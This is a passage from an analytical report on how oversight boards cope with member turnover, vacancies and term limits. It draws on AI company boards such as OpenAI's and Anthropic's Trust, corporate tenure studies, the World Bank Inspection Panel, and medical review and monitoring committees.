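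OpenAI's directors kept the formal power to choose their successors after they dismissed Sam Altman, but they had to agree on names with him while most of the company's employees threatened to leave. A rule that only members may fill seats keeps managers out of the choice only while the members are able to refuse their demands.

The episode also violates the formula's assumptions that members leave independently and with a constant yearly probability. Eight of the nine people who sat on the board in January 2023 had left by the end of November, five of them in the final two weeks.

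*Co-opted Boards* measures the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and one of the six directors on the 2023 board had joined since then, or 17%. On the seven-member board of March 2024 it was five, or 71%. The low 2023 score fits the general finding that boards with less co-option are more willing to act against a chief executive. But Toner, the one co-opted director in 2023, also voted to dismiss Altman. The measure describes a tendency across thousands of companies and can be quite wrong about an individual director.

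### What an empty seat does to a vote

A vacancy changes the balance of votes on a board even if no one else leaves or changes their mind. Kreps's resignation left Anthropic's board split evenly between the Trust's directors and those of the other stockholders, so the chief executive's tie-breaking vote became important. According to loops, he can use it only if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

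Anthropic is a Delaware company. By default under Delaware law, a board meeting needs a quorum of more than half of all seats, including empty ones, and a motion passes with a majority of the directors present. The table uses these defaults, though a company's own rules can change them within limits.

| | All seven seats filled | One Trust seat empty |
|---|---|---|
| Directors elected by the Trust | 4 | 3 |
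| Directors elected by other stockholders | 3 | 3 |
| Directors needed for a quorum | 4 | 4 |
| Can the Trust's directors form a quorum alone? | Yes | No |
| Result if the two groups disagree | The Trust's directors win 4–3 | 3–3, and the chief executive decides |

If one of the Trust's four directors resigns, the deciding vote moves from the Trust's side to the company's chief executive, who has the casting vote in an even split. The four can meet and pass a motion without the other directors, but while one seat is empty, three directors can prevent a meeting by staying away.

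The conflict-of-interest exception would matter most in a vote on whether to dismiss him. He presumably could not break a tie. But a tied motion fails, so if he still had his ordinary vote, a 3–3 split would leave him in his job.

The example assumes that each group votes together, but directors often don't. The Trust's appointees owe the company the same legal duties as the other directors, and may well agree with the founders on most things. The vacancy matters for the rare decisions on which they disagree, which are the kind the Trust exists for.

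The Trust's directors had a majority for only five or six of the 28 weeks between 14 April and 27 October 2026. Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, which created the majority, on 14 April, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). An organisation chart by Palazzolo for The Information still listed Kreps on 18 May, but he had left by the end of that month. His seat was still empty on 27 October, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch article.

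loops thinks the Trust should "really get on filling that vacant seat". The trustees may have had good reasons to be slow, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a new director would need to be free of conflicts. They were also short of people themselves. Three of the five trustee seats were filled when Kreps left, and there were never more than four trustees in the months that followed. The same few people had to find both a director and their own new colleagues.

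### A check on the Trust's choices

Filling the seat may also take more than the trustees' decision. 凤凰网 reports that one of the Trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the Trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

If the committee objects, the Trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats, and it needs the fourth for a majority. An objection could help management even if the employees eventually sided with the Trust, because the chief executive would presumably keep his casting vote while the dispute left the seat empty.

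Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a place on the committee, according to the Reuters report published by KSL. A manager may therefore help decide whether to challenge the Trust's choice of a director.

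One argument for an employee vote is that it would guard against a reckless choice by the trustees, who answer to nobody outside the Trust. Many employees also joined Anthropic because of its stated mission. But employees work for the managers whom the directors oversee, and they may own shares whose value depends on the company's growth. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board within days.

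Anthropic could prevent most of this trouble without permanently taking away anyone's vote. The trustees could name a replacement for each of their directors in advance, so that a resignation left the seat empty for days instead of months. If no replacement were available, the company could suspend the chief executive's casting vote until the Trust filled its seat. Tied motions would then fail, and neither side would gain from a delay.

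## How long members should serve

New board members know little about the company, so its managers can easily steer them. As they serve longer, members learn which questions to ask and which past promises to check. But they also get to know the managers, and may become reluctant to embarrass people they like or to criticise plans they once approved.

Nobody has measured these two effects on voluntary oversight boards. Company directors again provide the best evidence.

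### Average tenure and company performance

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, looked for the point at which long service starts to do more harm than good. They studied 2,222 companies in the S&P 1500 from 1998 to 2010. For each company in each year, they calculated the outside directors' average time on the board, which had a mean of 8.2 years. They compared this average with Tobin's Q (roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets), adjusting for many features of the company, its board and its chief executive.

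Company value, measured by Tobin's Q, rose with directors' average tenure up to about 10 years and fell beyond that, though it was nearly flat between 8 and 11. Profits, acquisitions, the quality of the accounts and the chief executive's pay followed a similar pattern. The effect was small, with an increase in average tenure from five years to seven associated with a rise in Tobin's Q from about 1.70 to 1.72.

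Long tenure did more harm at companies with a powerful chief executive, such as a founder, while short tenure did more harm at companies whose results outside analysts found hard to forecast. Anthropic probably has both features, because a co-founder runs it and outsiders struggle to assess its technology. Overseers who serve too briefly or too long may therefore do more harm there than usual.

The pattern alone does not prove that tenure affects performance. A struggling company may have trouble recruiting new directors, so its existing directors stay longer. Huang and Hilary therefore examined 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, which changed a board's average tenure without anyone choosing it. Share prices rose by about 1% when a death moved the average towards 10 years and fell by about 1.4% when it moved the average away.

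Investors' reaction to a director's death is better evidence of cause than the main comparison, but it shows only what investors expected, and they may have been reacting to something else about the director. Neither test measures whether a board prevents harm to the public.

The 10-year figure is also the average time directors have served at one moment, not the total time each should serve. If every director served 20 years and their start dates were evenly spread, the average at any moment would be 10 years. A nine-year limit would hold the average to about four and a half years. In October 2026, Anthropic's four trustees had served an average of 14 months.

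Other studies are more favorable to long service. *Outside Director Tenure Limit* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) reviews several of them. Dou, Sahgal and Zhang found that long-serving independent directors at US companies attended more meetings and sat on more committees. Companies with more of these directors paid their chief executives less, were quicker to replace them after poor results, and were less likely to misreport profits deliberately.

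Bonini and colleagues found that long-serving directors added more value at complex companies and at those where the chief executive had changed during the director's service. That may explain part of the disagreement. A director who has outlasted two chief executives knows the company well and doesn't owe the current one their seat, which fits the earlier finding that directors who predate the chief executive are tougher. At a company still run by its founder, a long-serving director has the knowledge but not that independence.

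### Nine-year limits

Many regulators have set a limit of about nine years, though some limits are more binding than others. When Huang and Hilary wrote in 2018, boards were expected under the UK's corporate governance code to explain why any director who had served longer still counted as independent. Hong Kong had a nine-year limit that shareholders could vote to waive.

Singapore made its nine-year limit for independent directors mandatory in January 2023. It had previously let them stay longer if they won two separate shareholder votes, one of them among smaller shareholders. The Business Times' *Nine-year rule for IDs a necessary but small step* (2023) reports that Malaysia also found such votes inadequate and set a firm limit of 12 years. The Philippines no longer allows extensions beyond nine years, according to GMA News' *SEC imposes stricter 9-year term limit on independent directors*.

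These rules often limit how long a company can call someone independent, but that person may stay on the board under another label. Among the non-executive directors whom Singapore's main-board companies classed as non-independent, the share who had served more than nine years rose from 40% at the end of 2022 to 45.1% two years later. The Singapore Institute of Directors, quoted in The Edge Singapore's *Fewer long-serving directors*, thinks companies had most likely relabelled some of their independent directors. A voluntary board with a term limit would need to close the same loophole, for instance by barring former members from paid advisory work for the company.

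Guo, Liu and Nari Abyaneh (2025) studied policies that force independent directors to retire at US public companies between 1994 and 2020. Companies with such policies tended to be worth more. Companies that most needed monitoring were more likely to adopt one, and those that most needed advice were less likely to. By analogy, a limit on how long members serve would be better suited to a board that checks managers than to a council that only advises them.

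### Korea's six-year limit

South Korea provides a rare test of forcing long-serving directors to leave. Since early 2020, it has barred listed companies from re-electing an outside director who has served more than six years at the company or more than nine across its business group. The government had already applied the rule to financial companies in 2016. Kim and colleagues studied 1,839 non-financial companies, 637 of which had at least one director over the limit. Of the 803 directors over the limit, 386 left at the first annual meetings under the rule.

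Investors seemed to approve of the plan. In the days after the government announced it, shares in companies with long-serving directors who would have to leave did better than shares in similar companies without such directors. The effect depended heavily on how well a company was run. Kim and colleagues estimated that having such a director was associated with a share-price gain of about 7% at companies with the worst governance rating and a loss of about 5% at those with the best. The announcement included other reforms, but prices followed a similar pattern four months later, when the government published the final rule by itself.

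Korean companies must also disclose how each outside director votes. At the affected companies in 2018 and 2019, long-serving directors cast about 15 of their 22,454 votes against proposals (0.067%), and other outside directors cast about 28 of 18,611 (0.150%). The relative difference is large, but it is based on very few opposing votes.

The new directors who replaced long-serving ones voted against 0.177% of proposals over the next two years, about three times their predecessors' rate. But dissent jumped in 2021 among both first-term and second-term directors, so something besides turnover may have contributed.

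Some companies found ways around the limit. Audit committee members could stay if the company failed to elect a successor, and a few companies lengthened directors' terms from two years to three so that the terms would not yet have expired. Kim and colleagues found only six companies that extended a long-serving director's stay at the 2020 meetings. Those companies' share prices fell sharply, but the sample is too small to conclude much.

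Korea's business lobby objects that the limit stops directors from building expertise. Choi's *Tenure of Outside Directors in Korean Large Corporations* cites a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry report that put average tenure at large companies at about two and a half years, roughly half the average in advanced markets such as the United States. The chamber represents the companies whose managers these directors oversee, but its concern fits Huang and Hilary's curve and the losses at Korea's best-run companies.

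A new term limit can also remove many experienced people at once. Kim reports in *Term Limits Lead to Replacement of 84 Outside Directors at Major Corporations* that the terms of 346 outside directors in large Korean business groups ended in March 2021, and that a new limit barred 84 of them from reappointment.

### Dissent near the end of a term

Whether a member wants another term may matter more than how many years they have served. China limits independent directors to two three-year terms at a company and makes companies disclose directors' objections, so researchers can see when directors speak up.

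Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were more likely to object after the chair who had appointed them left, and in the 60 days before either they or the chair left. This 60-day window made up 4% of the average director's service but contained 27% of the objections, so objections were about nine times as frequent then as in the rest of a director's service.

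The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), explains this as the end of an exchange of favours. Directors who feel they owe the chair for their seat support the chair, and that obligation ends when either of them leaves. Objections in a director's last 60 days could have other explanations. A crisis could cause both the objection and the departure, or the director could lose the seat for objecting. The finding about chairs who have already left is harder to explain in other ways, though a new chair might also bring more controversial proposals.

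*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) compared directors who voted on the same proposal, using 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 to which at least one independent director had objected. When directors disagreed about a proposal, those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to object than those in their second and final term. Industry experience did not explain the gap.

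First-term directors had reason to be cautious, since companies reappointed 44.6% of directors who objected and 55.6% of those who did not. With three-year terms, an 11-point lower chance of reappointment costs a director about a third of a year's pay on average (0.11 × 3 = 0.33).

The longer-term effect of objecting on a director's career is less clear. Ma and Khanna found that objecting made directors more likely to stop serving on boards altogether, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of annual income. Jiang and colleagues found that objectors gained more seats at other companies.

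In Korea, by contrast, second-term directors did not object significantly more than first-term directors after 2020, even though they knew the limit barred their re-election. Kim and colleagues suggest that some may have hoped for a seat at another company in the same business group. Khanna and Ma (2013) also warn against applying their results outside China, where a disclosed objection is a serious matter and boards work hard to avoid one.

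The Chinese evidence applies most directly to seats that the company decides whether to renew, as may happen on an advisory council. It is less relevant to the Oversight Board and the Trust, where fellow members vote on renewals. Even so, a member who waits until the last two months of a term to object leaves colleagues little time to use what that member knows. A single term removes the reason to wait, unless the member hopes for some other reward from the company.

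### Three designs for a nine-seat board

Staggering terms limits how much experience a board loses at once. Suppose a new board has nine seats with three-year terms and no renewals. Three founding members serve for one year, three for two years and three for three years. All later members serve three years. The table shows who remains immediately after each change on this board and on one where all nine terms end together.

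| End of year | Staggered: members who remain | Staggered: their combined years of service | Together: members who remain | Together: their combined years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The staggered board always has six members with at least a year's experience, and from the second year on, three of them have served for two years. Staggering therefore avoids a year in which every member is new. It doesn't raise average experience, because the other board cycles through 0, 9 and 18 years of combined service, which also averages 9.

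Unplanned departures reduce this benefit. If each of the six continuing members has a 5% chance of leaving during the year, close to the rate for the Oversight Board's founding members, an average of 5.7 will remain. At 37%, the rate for Anthropic's trustees, an average of only 3.8 will remain.

A board can stagger either renewable or single terms. The next table compares three designs that each let a member serve up to nine years.

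| Nine-seat board | Fewest members left after a scheduled change | Renewal votes a member faces in nine years | Yearly rounds of appointments needed to replace a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year renewable terms, all ending together | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Three-year renewable terms, three ending each year | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine-year single terms, one ending each year | 8 | 0 | 5 |

Short renewable terms let a board drop a poor member quickly, but they give the most influence to whoever controls renewals. A long single term, such as nine years, removes that influence, but it protects lazy members as well as brave ones, so the board needs a fair way to remove people for misconduct. A long term also doesn't stop members from leaving early for another job, as two of Anthropic's trustees did.

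Three-year staggered terms are a compromise, and some evidence favours the mix of old and new members they produce. Huang and Hilary found that a long average tenure did less harm to company value when directors' lengths of service varied widely. In China, where hardly any listed company staggers its directors' terms, Jiang and colleagues found more objections on boards where lengths of service varied more. But staggering slows reform as much as it slows a takeover, so a board that managers have already filled with allies would take just as long to repair.

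### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates communities' complaints that the Bank has broken its own policies, has long limited its members to a single term. Its founding resolution (World Bank, 1993) gave the Panel three members, each with a non-renewable five-year term. Only the Bank's executive directors, who represent its member countries, can remove a member, and only for cause.

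The resolution also permanently bans members from working for the Bank afterwards, and it requires Bank staff to wait two years after leaving before they can join the Panel. Members therefore have no prospect of a renewal or a later job at the Bank. A new resolution by the World Bank (2025) kept all these rules.

Accountability Counsel (2017), an organisation that helps communities bring such complaints, praised the Panel's safeguards in a review. People inside and outside the Bank overwhelmingly told the reviewers that the non-renewable term was the "single most important independence pillar". This is strong evidence of the rule's reputation, but the reviewers did not compare the Panel's findings with those of a similar body whose members could seek another term.

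The Panel's terms are staggered, but unevenly. The first three members received terms of three, four and five years. If every member serves a full term, seats change hands in years 3, 4 and 5, then in years 8, 9 and 10, and so on. After the change in year 5, the two remaining members will have served only one and two years. Changing one seat every 20 months would always leave someone with more than three years' experience.

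The Panel therefore relies on its staff for much of its institutional memory, so their independence matters too. Accountability Counsel's *2014 Inspection Panel Secretariat Crisis* criticises a rule change that let the Panel's executive secretary come from the Bank's management and return there after a five-year term. The Panel's own members had proposed the change. Their single terms removed one reason to please the Bank, but did not guarantee they would protect the Panel's independence.

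A single term also doesn't stop managers from influencing who gets the seat. The Bank's president nominates members after consulting the executive directors, who then appoint them. For a vacancy in 2017, the Inspection Panel announced a selection committee made up of the Bank's chief executive, its general counsel and two executive directors. Accountability Counsel and several partners asked the Bank in a joint letter to include outsiders, such as representatives of civil society, according to Accountability Counsel's *2017 Inspection Panel Member Selection Process*. But the risk of co-option is smaller than with renewable seats, because managers get only one chance to influence each member.

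Campaigners also think the Panel has too little power. It can't open an investigation on its own initiative, which Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* calls a significant gap. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector projects, can open one even when local people are afraid to complain. Still, urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), a civil society statement, credits the two bodies with more than thirty years of documenting harm and forcing the Bank to respond.

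In June 2026 the boards of the World Bank Group decided to merge the Panel, the Ombudsman and a dispute resolution service into one body under a director general. The World Bank (2026) states that this body will report to the boards and operate independently of management, and that its rules should not fall below existing standards. According to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), civil society groups remain worried about the new body's independence. In July the Bank had not yet developed the policy framework for the merger, so it was unclear whether the single term and the employment ban would survive.

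## How research and hospital committees cope with turnover

Medicine has relied on committees of part-time experts for decades. Institutional review boards decide whether research on people may go ahead. Data monitoring committees examine a clinical trial's results while it is running and can advise the sponsor to stop it. Hospital ethics committees advise on hard decisions about patients, such as whether to withdraw life support. Like the members of technology companies' oversight boards, most members of these committees have other jobs, so the committees need ways of working that survive a change of members.

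### What US law requires of a review board

Congress made review boards a condition of federal health research grants in 1974. It acted after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades and did not offer them penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The country now has about 2,300 boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

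The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and an outside member who has no affiliation with the institution and no immediate relative with one. Klitzman notes in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that an office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, lets one person fill both the nonscientist and outside roles. If that person leaves, the board loses two required perspectives.

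When a study needs the full board's approval, more than half of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. A nine-member board can therefore meet with five members and approve a study with three votes. If the board's only nonscientist is absent, it cannot approve the study even when the other eight members attend.

The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025) bars the board from voting when too few members remain because some left early or stepped out over a conflict of interest. Voting can resume once enough return. The university also postpones a study when nobody present has the background to review research on that type of participant.

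A missing member can hold up approvals at a review board, and researchers can't start without approval. The institution therefore has a reason to fill the seat quickly, even if it would prefer a less critical board. At Anthropic, by contrast, one empty seat on the board of directors moved the deciding vote to the chief executive.

The rules require every board to have an outside member, but GAO points out that a board can vote without that person present. Among the university and hospital boards it interviewed, GAO found a stricter practice of requiring an outside member at every meeting.

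Federal regulations bar members from reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, but members do not always comply. In a 2015 survey by Campbell and colleagues, which GAO cites, 25% of the academic board members who reported having conflicts had voted on a study that involved one.

### How long members stay

Nobody seems to have published a national turnover rate for review boards, and the existing evidence is mixed. In 2000 Sengupta and Lo surveyed 32 nonscientist and outside members from 11 boards and found they had served an average of 8.4 years. Klitzman, who interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members between 2007 and 2009, reported that many boards struggled to keep qualified outside members and to avoid "fairly rapid turnover".

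If every member were equally likely to leave in any year, an average of 8.4 years served so far would imply an exit rate of about 0.12 a year (1 ÷ 8.4). That is higher than the rate for the Oversight Board's founders but far lower than that for Anthropic's trustees. But a survey of current members mostly misses people who joined and soon left.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A board has two outside seats for 20 years. One person holds the first seat the whole time, and a new person takes the second each year. A survey on a random day would find that the two current members had served an average of about five years so far. Yet 21 people have held the seats, for an average of less than two years each (40 seat-years ÷ 21 people). If the last two members leave at the end of the period, the exit rate is 21 ÷ 40, or about 0.53 exits per seat per year.

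Klitzman suspects that something like this happened in Sengupta and Lo's survey, and that many outside members leave early because they feel ill prepared or overwhelmed. He adds that the sample may have included hospital employees, such as social workers, who count as nonscientists and might stay longer than outsiders. His own evidence is limited too, because he interviewed mainly the people who run boards and did not count departures.

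The difficulty also exists outside the United States. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, which drew on 84 committee chairs, describes community representatives as hard to keep. It treats long service as an advantage because experienced members review studies faster.

A better figure should be fairly easy to produce. US boards must keep a current list of members by name, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *IRB Committee Membership* states that the university also keeps previous lists. Anyone with access to enough old lists could count the departures.

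### Workload, pay and respect

RAND surveyed US institutional review boards (IRBs) before new federal rules took effect in 2019. PRIM&R, an association for research ethics professionals, summarized the survey in *RAND Corporation Report on IRB Demographics and Function*, which gives totals of 3,411 registered boards, about 30,229 members and 818,125 active studies, or roughly nine members per board and 27 active studies per member.

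A 1998 report counted 284,000 reviews by 6,923 members, or 41 each. The work has not necessarily become lighter since then, because the two reports used different methods and one counted active studies while the other counted reviews. Many of the people RAND surveyed said that boards had taken on extra duties, such as checking compliance with medical privacy law. *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics Prior to the 2019 Implementation* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019), which describes the survey, also found wide variation in boards' size and resources, so an average is a poor guide to any one board.

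*The Silent Majority*, a study of board meetings at eight leading academic medical centres, found that the chair and the assigned reviewers contributed most of the discussion, while the other members said little. It concluded that smaller boards might do equally good work. These findings suggest that losing a chair could affect continuity far more than losing a quieter member, a difference that a simple exit rate would not show.

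Some boards Klitzman studied paid outside members for their time or parking but did not pay other members. MRCT Center's *Approaches to Support IRB Members* (2022) recommends giving outside members a stipend, along with a computer and internet access if they need them. A little evidence supports such advice. In *Factors That Influence Institutional Review Board Members’ Commitment to Their Role Responsibilities*, Whicher, Currie and Taylor (2009) linked commitment to adequate pay, a supportive chair, training and length of service, among other things. They called the study exploratory, and they measured commitment by things like preparation time and willingness to attend, not by whether people stayed.

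Money may matter less to outside members than how their colleagues treat them. In Sengupta and Lo's survey, 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the board's scientists, and 78% wanted more education for the role, although 72% held advanced degrees. Their experiences were still positive overall, according to *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, a trade press report on the survey. But long-serving members dominate such a sample, and they presumably found the role bearable.

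Other boards seem to do better. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes a study in which 28 nonscientists on the NIH's boards reported that other members listened to them. Some of the nonscientists were affiliated with the institution, which may have made it easier for them to speak up.

Klitzman's interviews suggest how a newcomer can get lost. One long-serving administrator, who was not a scientist, told him that "sometimes I think my questions are stupid". Most outside members received little or no orientation, and one was told only to do what everyone else was doing. A technology company that appoints a child psychologist or a human rights lawyer to a board full of engineers could easily lose that member for the same reason, without any dispute over policy.

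### Monitoring a trial while it runs

Turnover is harder for data monitoring committees because their members see confidential comparisons of the treatments while a trial is running. The trial's doctors and sponsor normally should not see these. Doctors who knew that a drug was ahead might steer certain patients towards the trial, and a sponsor might change the trial to suit the results. When a committee member leaves, the replacement therefore cannot ask the sponsor what the earlier comparisons showed.

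The main tool is a charter, which the committee and the people running the trial ideally agree on before any results arrive. The DAMOCLES Study Group, a British research team, reviewed how existing committees worked and then published a standard template in *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees* (2005). It covers who sits on the committee, what conflicts of interest members must declare, who sees which data and how members reach decisions.

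It also has a rule for members who miss meetings. After one missed meeting, the organisers make sure the member can attend the next. After a second, they ask whether the member wants to stay, and after a third they replace the member. The rule addresses a problem that an exit rate doesn't measure, since a person can stop contributing long before formally leaving.

Meetings usually have an open session and a closed one. The sponsor and the trial's investigators can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the confidential report attend the closed session, where they compare the treatments. Guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2006 recommends that this statistician be independent of the sponsor and that the minutes of closed sessions stay confidential until the trial ends.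 A new member can then learn the committee's history from the statistician and the minutes without the sponsor learning it too.

Numerical thresholds set in advance also let new members follow decisions made by their predecessors. Each look at unfinished results is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If the treatments are equally good and a committee checks the results at five evenly spaced points, applying the usual 5% significance threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

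Many committees therefore use stricter thresholds early on. Under one common method, O'Brien–Fleming, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first of five looks, 0.008 at the third and 0.041 at the last. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments were equally good.) A member who joins just before the third look uses the same 0.008 threshold that the previous member would have used. But the threshold is only a guide. Members also weigh side effects and evidence from other trials, and that judgement is much harder to pass on to a new member.

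Most of these arrangements are recommended practice. FDA regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent, though funders often require one too. In February 2024 the FDA published draft guidance to replace its 2006 guidance, but such guidance does not bind sponsors. The DAMOCLES group studied how committees operated, but it did not test whether committees that used its charter lost fewer members or made better decisions.

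A dispute in March 2021 shows what a committee can do when it can take an objection outside the company. AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large, mostly US trial. That night the trial's monitoring committee told the company and US government agencies that the announcement might have relied on outdated data. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, made the concern public within hours. According to press reports, the committee wrote that the figure was probably between 69% and 74%. Three days after the first announcement, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%.

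The members could be heard without resigning because they could take their concern to a public body that had helped to fund the trial and had no reason to protect the company's announcement. Axon's advisers could complain only to the company or the press. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because governments around the world were watching the trial. The correction was only three percentage points, and the public rebuke may have damaged confidence in the vaccine more than such a small change justified.

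### Ethics advice in hospitals

Hospital ethics committees have far less structure. They, or smaller teams drawn from them, often provide ethics consultation, which is advice on a particular patient's case. In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals: A National Follow-Up Study* (2022), Ellen Fox and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, questioning the person at each who knew most about its ethics service. They compared the answers with those from a similar survey around 2000.

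US hospitals now carry out about 68,000 ethics consultations a year, 94% more than in 2000, but the median hospital handles only three. A member who attended every consultation there would see about nine cases in three years, so replacing members every few years leaves nobody with much practice. Even a decade of service would provide only about 30 cases. The median more than doubled at hospitals with at least 400 beds, so experience has become concentrated in the larger ones.

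In the earlier survey, only 41% of the people giving ethics advice had received formal, supervised training in ethics consultation. About two-thirds were physicians or nurses. The follow-up found no change in their level of education, and the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their ethics service fell from 28.0% to 19.1%. These figures come from one informant per hospital and cover members' practice and preparation but not how long they serve.

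Some committees have legal power despite this thin support, which keeps them in use but doesn't make up for their members' lack of experience. Texas law lets a hospital stop life-sustaining treatment if its committee agrees with a doctor that the treatment is inappropriate and no other provider will take the patient by the end of a waiting period. The state lengthened that period from 10 to 25 days in 2023.

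### What carries knowledge from one member to the next

Review boards offer the most evidence on how committees retain knowledge. GAO interviewed or collected written answers from 11 organisations that run these boards, six independent and five attached to universities, hospitals or similar institutions. The table compares their answers with the federal rules.

| | Federal rule for review boards | What the 11 organisations reported |
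|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Enough staff to support reviews and record-keeping | 10 have staff check submissions before members see them; 5 have regulatory specialists or lawyers at meetings |
| Written methods and records | Written procedures and minutes | 10 use checklists, worksheets or similar tools; 9 use electronic management systems |
| Preparing members | Members must be qualified, but the rule sets no minimum | 10 give new members an orientation; all 11 provide or require continuing education; 10 formally evaluate members |

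GAO chose its small sample for variety, so the counts in the right-hand column don't show how common these practices are nationally. GAO's figures on orientation differ from Klitzman's interviews, perhaps because practice improved after 2009 or because GAO's sample was better organised than most. Neither source measured whether these practices help a board decide consistently after a member leaves. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) also found little evidence on which mix of expertise and training works best.

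Permanent staff probably do the most to help boards cope with turnover. They know what the board decided last year, and they can tell a new member why a consent form needs a certain paragraph. One institution that Klitzman studied had 220 board members and employed someone full time to find, train and keep them. A technology company's board with five or ten members would not need such a person, but even one permanent secretary could keep its files and explain old disputes.

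The risk is that staff gain power as members come and go. Staff who check every submission first can influence which problems members notice, and at a university board they usually work for the institution whose research is under review. The same worry arose over the executive secretary of the World Bank's Inspection Panel. Some independent boards in GAO's sample, which charge for their reviews, keep members and review staff apart from the employees who sell their company's other services. A voluntary board's staff would need similar protection from the technology company's managers.

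Written records are cheaper and harder to influence afterwards. Federal rules require a review board's minutes to summarise disputed issues and how members resolved them, so newcomers can use the minutes much like precedents. But the board does not have to follow its earlier decisions, and it must keep a study's records for only three years after the research ends. To preserve its reasoning for longer, a board could keep a short, searchable note of each hard decision and the reasons for it, including the losing side's arguments.

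Alternates are people who train in advance and vote when a regular member is absent. The University of Nevada, Reno keeps a roster of them. Suppose a board needs a nonscientist present to approve anything, and its only nonscientist attends 90% of meetings. Without an alternate, the board cannot approve anything at one meeting in ten. With a nonscientist alternate who is also available 90% of the time, and whose absences are unrelated to the regular member's, it cannot approve anything at one meeting in a hundred.

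An alternate who already knows the work could also fill a vacant seat immediately. This would suit a board such as Anthropic's Trust, where seats have stayed empty for months, though the company would have to trust more people with confidential information. None of these studies measured whether alternates, or staggered terms on review boards, preserve knowledge, so the case for both rests on reasoning and boards' experience. Federal rules do not set the length of a review board term, and Klitzman found that it varied.

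Legal standing protects the review process more than any particular board. Federal regulations let a board reject a study, and the institution's officials cannot then approve it. The board must explain the rejection in writing and let the researcher respond. New members therefore take over both the power to reject studies and a procedure for using it, while the powers of new members on a voluntary board depend on what the company has promised.

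But an institution can often use a different board. GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of the investigational drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. These boards are attractive partly because they have experience with trials at many sites, but a board that depends on fees also has a reason not to drive customers away. In an earlier undercover test, GAO asked three independent boards to review a study of a medical device it had made up, and one of them, which later closed, approved the study.

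Federal inspectors rarely check the boards. The FDA averaged 133 board inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the other responsible office aimed for three or four routine ones a year. At that pace, inspectors would reach each of the 2,300 boards about once every 17 years. The FDA has since told GAO that it plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years. The other office has a continuity problem of its own. It reported in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its improvements.

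## How companies remove members or close a board

A technology company can close a voluntary board and continue its work without finding a replacement, unless it has limited its own freedom to do so in a charter, a contract or a trust. By contrast, if a US university closed its research review board, it would have to find another one before starting new federally funded studies on people.

### Four ways to end oversight

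A company can end oversight without any member resigning. It can decline to renew members when their terms end, change the rules they work under, cut the board's funding, or abolish the board. The table shows what a founding document could require in each case and what the company could still do.

| Method | What a founding document could require | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to renew members | Long single terms, or renewal votes by fellow members | Wait for terms to end and try to influence who comes next |
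| Changing the rules | The board's consent to any change in its powers, membership or removal rules | Break the rules and risk a claim for breach of contract |
| Cutting money | Payment years in advance into a trust that the company cannot revoke | Stop adding money |
| Abolishing the body | A minimum lifetime, a notice period and a published final report | Stop cooperating, or let the commitment expire |

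The rule on amendments matters most, because a company that can change the oversight board's charter without anyone else's consent can remove every other protection in it. Suppose a charter allows dismissal only for misconduct but lets the company's directors amend it by a simple majority. The directors could delete the misconduct clause and then dismiss a board member who criticizes the company, without breaking any rule.

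Someone must also be able to enforce the document. Board members may not want to sue the company, and the people the board is supposed to protect usually have no right to sue. A promise to a public authority, such as the conditions that state attorneys general set for OpenAI, is harder to drop quietly.

### FIFA's outside overseers, 2011 to 2017

The closest comparison outside technology is FIFA, which governs world football. Under public pressure, its leaders brought in outsiders to reform and oversee it, and later clashed with several of them. The comparison is imperfect because FIFA is made up of more than 200 national associations, which elect its president at its Congress, and because some of its committees could investigate officials or bar them from office.

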